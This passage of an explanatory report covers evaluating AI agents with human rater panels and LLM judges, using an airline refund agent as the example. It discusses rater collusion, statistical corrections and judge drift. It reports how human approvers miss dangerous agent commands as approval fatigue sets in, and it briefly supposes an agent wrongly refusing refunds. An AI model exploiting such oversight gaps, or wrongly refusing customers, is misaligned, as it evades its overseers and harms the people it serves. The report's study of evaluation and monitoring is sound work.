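Raters can also agree on their verdicts in advance. Five clerks who decide in a group chat to approve every refusal would still have genuine credentials and vote only once each. Fleisig and colleagues warn that strategic voting is hard to detect if it is spread across a group or if each person manipulates only some of their votes.

A platform can count a known group as a single voter. Idena did this with its pools, so in May 2022 the accounts outside pools had about 89% of the voting power despite making up only 27% of the network. But this works only for groups the platform can detect, and treating colleagues as one voter would be unfair if they reached their verdicts separately.

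A careless or corrupt issuer could also certify 30 people who don't exist, and even an honest one can exclude real people. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, two of the researchers behind personhood credentials warn that a single issuer might have too much power, and that enrolling in person could be dangerous in some countries. They recommend having several issuers, which gives people more choice but also more chances to obtain a second credential that the same pool will accept.

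### Defences and their cost to privacy

Most defences against these problems require the platform to learn more about its raters:

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| A face or iris check before each session | Selling a credential outright | Repeated biometric scans |
| Monitoring of typing and mouse movements | Using software to do the work or changing workers during a session | A behavioural profile that could link accounts under different pseudonyms |
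| Live supervision by video and screen sharing | Using a chatbot or handing the task to someone else | The supervisor sees the rater's face, room and screen |
| Comparison of payments, internet addresses and voting patterns | Running many rented accounts or colluding | The platform learns who may know or live with whom |
| A deposit that the credential's original owner can always withdraw | Selling a credential, because the buyer can't trust the seller | Little loss of privacy, but some people can't afford the deposit |
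| Hidden cases with known answers | Careless or incompetent rating | Little loss of privacy |

A rater can pass a face check and then let someone else do the rating. Repeating the check may not prevent this, since Idena's hired members turned up for every test. Running the check on the rater's own phone is more private than sending the scan to a company, but the platform then has to trust that nobody has tampered with the phone.

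In *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, Agrawal argues for monitoring behaviour. People type, move a mouse and tire in characteristic ways, and imitating this convincingly over millions of sessions would be expensive. Agrawal accepts that AI will eventually copy some of these patterns, but argues that a defence only has to make forgery cost more than it earns. That standard is sensible, but Agrawal's company, Roundtable, sells this kind of monitoring, and the article gives no measurements of how well it works. Monitoring behaviour also wouldn't detect a person who reads a chatbot's verdict on another device and clicks the same answer.

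The right defences depend on who the raters are. A public leaderboard with thousands of anonymous voters would benefit much more from personhood credentials than an airline that uses five of its own clerks. A company that hires experts online falls in between, and could reserve the more intrusive checks for work where a rigged result would do serious harm.

### Distinct people with shared errors

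Even if all 71 people in the opening example are real, attentive and honest, they may not provide 71 independent opinions. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that people with the same interests and information can act as a bloc without agreeing to do so.

Suppose each rater's score has a random error with a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error of n raters, which is its typical squared size, is:

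(s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be s² ÷ n. The number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average is therefore:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 71 raters and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of raters is 71 ÷ (1 + 70 × 0.3) = 71 ÷ 22, or about 3.2. The table shows the effective number for other panels.

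| Raters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 71 | 71 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 1 |

The last column describes a Sybil attack, in which 30 accounts repeat one person's errors and are worth one rater. Proof of uniqueness can remove those copies but not the errors that different people share. At a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of raters would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

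The formula assumes that every rater is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, so it is only a rough guide for a real panel. The correlation must be between the raters' errors, not their verdicts, since two excellent raters will often agree because they are both right. The airline could estimate it by giving raters cases with known answers and checking whether they tend to miss the same ones.

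Reducing the correlation between raters can help more than adding raters. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, which is more than 71 raters with a correlation of 0.3 provide. The airline could look for less correlated raters among clerks who trained at different companies, and should have them record their verdicts before they discuss a case.

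## Judging more decisions than people can review

Even a well-chosen panel can judge only a small share of an agent's decisions. An airline can have its clerks review a sample of conversations and leave the rest to an LLM judge, but it then needs to know what it can conclude from the sample and how far to trust the LLM judge.

### Volume, approval and cost

The use of agents is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents built on today's most capable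 models, though demand may be lower.

People who review agents' actions one at a time tend to approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

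Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Because the experiment compared only responses to dangerous commands, it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe ones. The decline over a session is still good evidence that people review less carefully when they have to approve many requests in a row.

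Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected some good plans because they wanted something else. But the difference suggests that an airline would learn more by asking its clerks for a few substantial judgements than for hundreds of quick approvals.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can prevent harm, but it doesn't record whether the decisions the user let pass were right.

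A careful verdict is expensive. For *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, a study of AI judges, de Wynter (2026) hired annotators through an agency at rates starting at $28.70 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute review costs just under $10. The PhD-level experts who checked claims in AI-written research reports took longer, about 25 minutes per claim. If the airline's agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take about 208 clerks working eight-hour shifts and cost about $48,000 a day at $28.70 an hour.

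### Harm once in 10,000 decisions

Suppose the airline wants to be 95% confident that its agent makes a harmful decision less than once in 10,000 times. Its clerks review decisions chosen at random. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of finding no harmful decisions in n reviews would be:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. The clerks therefore have to review 30,000 decisions and find nothing harmful. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 10,000 hours and costs about $287,000.

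An agent that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harmful decisions is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, there is a 78% chance that 30,000 decisions will include at least one harmful one. The agent would need a rate of about one in 100,000 to have a 74% chance of passing. A test that tolerates one harmful decision needs about 47,000 reviews.

The calculation also assumes that the clerks notice every harmful decision. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have to review about 220,000 decisions without finding a harmful one to reach the same conclusion.

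False alarms cause further work. Suppose harm occurs in exactly one decision in 10,000, and the clerks catch all of it but also wrongly flag 5% of sound decisions. The expected results of 30,000 reviews are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sound decisions | 1,500 | 28,497 | 29,997 |

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. A second clerk could recheck the 1,503 flagged decisions in about 500 hours. If the second clerk also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, about 75 false alarms would remain. There would probably be more, because a decision that looks bad to one clerk is more likely to look bad to another. The airline could reduce false alarms by requiring clerks to name the clause or booking record that the agent ignored each time they flag a decision.

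### Sampling by risk

The airline could save most of this work by concentrating on decisions that could do serious harm. When Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Suppose the airline's agent makes a million decisions, of which 8,000 are irreversible, and that all serious harm comes from those 8,000. An overall rate of one harmful decision in 10,000 would mean 100 harmful decisions, or one in 80 of the irreversible ones. The clerks can be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that if they review about 240 randomly chosen irreversible decisions and find none harmful, which takes 80 hours instead of 10,000.

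The saving depends on the assumption that the other 992,000 decisions are harmless. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund changes nothing in the database, so a search for irreversible actions would not find the refusal, even if the customer then misses a rent payment. Several small refunds can also together exceed a limit that none of them exceeds alone. Anthropic's labels came from its own model, Claude, which was given individual tool calls and their immediate context but not the agent's whole session.

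The airline should therefore keep sampling the decisions it considers safe. Suppose it reviews 10% of the irreversible decisions and 0.1% of the rest, about 1,800 decisions. To estimate the total number of harmful decisions, it has to count each one found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 1,000. If the clerks find two in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 20 harmful decisions in a million. Finding one in the second group as well would raise the estimate to 1,020. An estimate that depends so much on a single case is very uncertain, but that case would also be a good reason to reconsider which decisions count as safe.

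### Correcting an LLM judge with a human sample

An LLM judge can review every conversation, including the apparently safe ones. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that follow explicit checking procedures. For an airline, these might include looking up the booking. Such judges still make mistakes, so the airline needs to measure and correct those mistakes.

One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes, researchers increasingly use to evaluate AI. The judge labels a large number of cases and people label a small random sample. In the sample, the evaluator measures how much the judge's average differs from the human one, and then applies that difference to the judge's overall result:

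corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 refund decisions. The airline's clerks then label 200 further decisions, with these results:

| | Clerks pass | Clerks fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 131 | 29 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The clerks passed 136 and the judge 160, so the clerks' pass rate was 12 percentage points lower. The corrected estimate is 80% − 12% = 68%.

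In this example, the clerks' own pass rate is also 68%. The judge's contribution is to make the estimate more precise. The uncertainty of a corrected estimate comes mainly from the human sample and depends on how often the judge and the clerks disagree. Here they disagree on 34 of the 200 decisions, or 17%. The variance of the estimate is:

(0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 10,000 + (0.17 − 0.12²) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.00079

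Without the judge, the variance would be (0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 200, or about 0.00109. The correction reduces the margin of error from about 6.5 percentage points to 5.5. The airline would need about 274 labels to get the same precision from clerks alone, so the judge saves roughly a quarter of them. An evaluator can improve this slightly by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the clerks' own pass rate, which raises the saving in this example to about 35% with the best weights.

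If the judge and the clerks disagreed on more than about 23% of the decisions, the simple correction would give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. The weighted version avoids this problem, but a poor judge still adds little. The lenient judge that approved almost everything on τ²-bench would have reduced the number of reference labels needed by only about 2%.

The clerks also have to label a random sample of the decisions the airline wants to assess. If they label only the conversations that led to complaints, they will measure the judge's error on an unusual group. A correction measured on one agent may also be wrong for another, because a judge can be more lenient towards some agents than others. The method corrects only the overall pass rate, so the airline still won't know which of the 8,000 decisions the judge wrongly passed. The airline also can't learn much from 200 labels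 about harm that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction, which uses the judge's error rates directly. In the example, the judge passes 131 of the 136 good decisions (96%) and 29 of the 64 bad ones (45%). If these rates also hold for the other 10,000 decisions, a simple version of the correction gives (0.80 − 0.45) ÷ (0.96 − 0.45), which is again about 68%. But the rates may change if the new decisions are harder, so the airline still needs fresh human labels.

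Correcting for a known bias without checking its cause can make a judge worse. LLM judges often prefer longer answers, and one correction is to subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality, but made it harder to pick out the best summaries in a set where human raters scored longer ones higher. An airline should likewise be careful about marking down long conversations, because some are long only because the agent asked the right questions.

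Evaluators also need to keep human labels separate from a model's imitations of them. In one test set from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 examples and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. A new judge's agreement with the whole set would mostly measure its agreement with that model, a weakness the paper acknowledges. If both models made the same mistake, the results would not show it.

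### When the judge is no better than the agent

The possible saving is limited, even with an unlimited number of free verdicts from the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that:

largest share of human labels saved = ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the refund example, ρ² is about 0.35, so the saving could not go much above 35%.

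Dorner and colleagues then consider a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the agent it assesses. They prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 in this case, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, 10 of them bad, and the judge judges 10 of the 100 wrongly. If the judge catches every bad decision, all its mistakes are false alarms, so it flags 20 decisions and half of those flags are wrong. It can then save at most about 44% of the human labels. If it instead misses five bad decisions and wrongly flags five good ones, it can save at most about 20%.

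The proof applies to pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of human labels. It covers any correction that is right on average and does not model how the judge's errors vary between cases. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The argument matters most where judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier and the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from half of the labels to three-quarters.

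In the refund example, the judge is wrong about 17% of the decisions and the agent about 32%, so the judge could in principle have saved more than half of the labels. It saved much less because the limit describes the best possible case. The limit becomes more important as agents improve. Once an agent makes the right decision 95% of the time, the limit applies unless a judge agrees with the clerks more than 95% of the time. Even a judge with high agreement may save few labels. One that approves everything would agree with the clerks on 95% of the decisions but save none.

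Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many labels a judge could save on two standard tests of language models. In nearly every comparison, it could save less than half, and often much less. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. The same limit applies to people, so an airline should not expect cheap, poorly trained raters to replace much of its experts' work either.

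Without correction, a judge can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent makes the same decisions the judge would, and a second agent differs only in ten cases where it is right and the judge is wrong. The judge will mark the second agent down for all ten. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, with no further assumptions, an uncorrected judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to reliably rank models whose scores differ by only a few percentage points.

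### Turning experts' reasoning into standards

The savings would be greater if the judge made mistakes less often. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try to reduce mistakes by teaching AI judges how experts reason. They are all affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so they have an interest in the result.

They began with several hundred hours of interviews with experts, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of financial institutions. Interviewers showed the experts real AI outputs instead of asking for general principles, and asked what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group of in-house experts then turned the recurring patterns into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons.

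A largely separate group of experts used the standards to label examples. When they disagreed, a senior expert chose the final label. If the experts kept disagreeing about a standard, the researchers assumed it was probably unclear and revised it. Some disagreements reflected deeper differences between reasonable people, and the researchers sent these to a larger group, which took a majority vote if it could not agree. Once the standards were final, the researchers adjusted the AI judge to match the experts' labels but no longer changed the standards to suit the judge.

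The first application was AI answers about the news. Goldfarb and colleagues first measured how well two experts agreed when they applied the standards independently to examples that had not been used for tuning. On such examples, they then compared the AI judge's labels with the final expert labels using F1, a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none.

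| Question about the answer | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's match with expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types is this source? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The judge did well, but the two columns use different measures, so they don't show whether it was as consistent as a human expert. The experts' agreement about political lean was also just below the target of 0.67.

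Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two built by coding agents from a short description of the task. Their judge agreed closely with the experts about which sources were poor, with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. They conclude that encoding expert reasoning made the difference. But the coding agents saw no expert labels, invented their own rating scales and could revise their work only once. The advantage may therefore have come as much from the labels and the extra tuning as from the interviews.

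Even the expert-guided judge was much weaker at assessing whole answers. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores. A judge that classifies most individual sources correctly can therefore still be poor at identifying the best answers.

Judging news answers resembles judging agents' decisions in some ways. The neutrality standards start with the kind of request the user made, because a good answer to a factual question differs from a good answer to a request for one side of an argument. A refund judge would similarly need to establish whether the agent should have acted, refused or asked a question. But a news judge can assess a finished answer, whereas a refund judge has to work out what the agent knew at each moment and what else it could have done. Whether a broadcaster is state-controlled is also closer to a matter of fact than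 whether an agent should have offered a voucher. The method looks promising for questions with a clear policy, but the news results are weak evidence that it would work for judging decisions about planning or priorities.

Zhou and colleagues tested an AI judge on a task closer to planning. Three experts compared pairs of systems that design evaluations for agents, and the judge made the same 40 comparisons. It chose the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of them, but agreed with the experts on which system had the better plan in only half. The experts strongly favoured one system overall, so the judge could have done well at picking the overall winner just by favouring that system too.

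### Testing a judge without labels

All these methods need some human labels. De Wynter proposes a way to test a judge without any, based on a type of cryptographic proof in which someone proves they know something by answering unpredictable challenges.

The judge labels a case, then must produce a similar one that should get the same label. For a refused refund on an economy ticket, it might invent a customer with a different name and route but the same type of fare. A second program, the verifier, then chooses one of two checks at random. One tests whether the parts of the new case meet the same criteria as the parts of the original. The other tests whether both cases get the same results on the whole rubric. A judge that doesn't understand the rubric may be able to prepare for one check but not both.

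Under de Wynter's assumptions, the chance that a bluffing judge survives one round is one in four. After r rounds it is:

(1/4)ʳ

With three rounds, the chance is about 1.6%. The share of cases in which the judge passes every round then indicates how far to trust it.

In a test on chatbot answers in West Frisian, which has very few labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as both judge and verifier. It passed the challenges in about 87% of cases under the rubric de Wynter had prepared it for and in about 1% under a different one, so the method clearly distinguished the two.

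Although the judge passed the challenges, its labels under the familiar rubric matched native speakers' only 76% of the time. De Wynter had also used 500 labelled examples to choose the best instructions for the models, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when there are no labels to start with.

The proof assumes that the rubric fully determines the correct label, so a poor rubric can produce misplaced confidence, as De Wynter accepts. The airline could use the method to check whether a judge understands its four grounds for cancellation, but not whether those grounds are fair. The method would be even less useful for deciding when an agent should interrupt a customer, because people don't agree on the criteria.

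### Keeping the reference up to date

A judge can become outdated. If the airline changes what its insurance covers, a judge tuned to the old policy will keep approving refusals that are now wrong. The airline has to update the rubric, ask its clerks to relabel the affected cases and retest the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test questions from one round to the next so that they can compare results over time, and replace the rest to cover recent events. They keep the questions private so that developers can't tune models to them.

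Judges also do worse when the systems they assess change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each of three methods, producing nine judges that chose the correct answer from pairs of answers to mathematics problems. All nine were trained on answers from older, weaker models and were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones.

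Part of this drop may have occurred because the newer models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. To separate this effect from that of outdated training, Singh and colleagues trained another set of judges on the newer answers. These judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on the newer answers than the old judges, so at least some of the drop came from outdated training. They also did nearly as well as the old judges on the older answers. Training an existing judge further on new answers gave most of the same benefit, and nearly all of it for two of the three models.

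The judges were also less accurate on problems they had not seen in training in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. These were mathematics problems with known answers, so the size of the effect may be different for refunds. But an airline should expect to retest a judge whenever its agent gets a new model or takes on a new type of request.

Having people label a regular sample can catch some of these changes. If the clerks label 200 random decisions a month, the work takes about 67 hours and costs roughly $1,900 at de Wynter's lowest rate. With the figures in the refund example, the difference between the judge's pass rate and the clerks' would have to change by about eight percentage points from one month to the next to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Smaller changes would take several months to detect.

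The clerks' own standards may also change. The judge may seem to have become more lenient when the clerks have become stricter. The repeat cases mixed into their work can show which has changed.

The people who judge the decisions may also leave. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on executives' decisions, notes that a different group of evaluators would give different scores. Once the original experts are unavailable, adding a new model fairly may mean repeating the whole study. An airline can reduce this problem by replacing its raters gradually and having old and new raters judge some of the same cases.

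The airline also needs a way to train new clerks. Its current clerks learned to judge refunds by handling thousands of them and seeing which decisions turned out to be mistakes. If the agent takes over nearly all the refunds, few new clerks will get that practice, so the airline may have to leave some cases for people to handle from start to finish.
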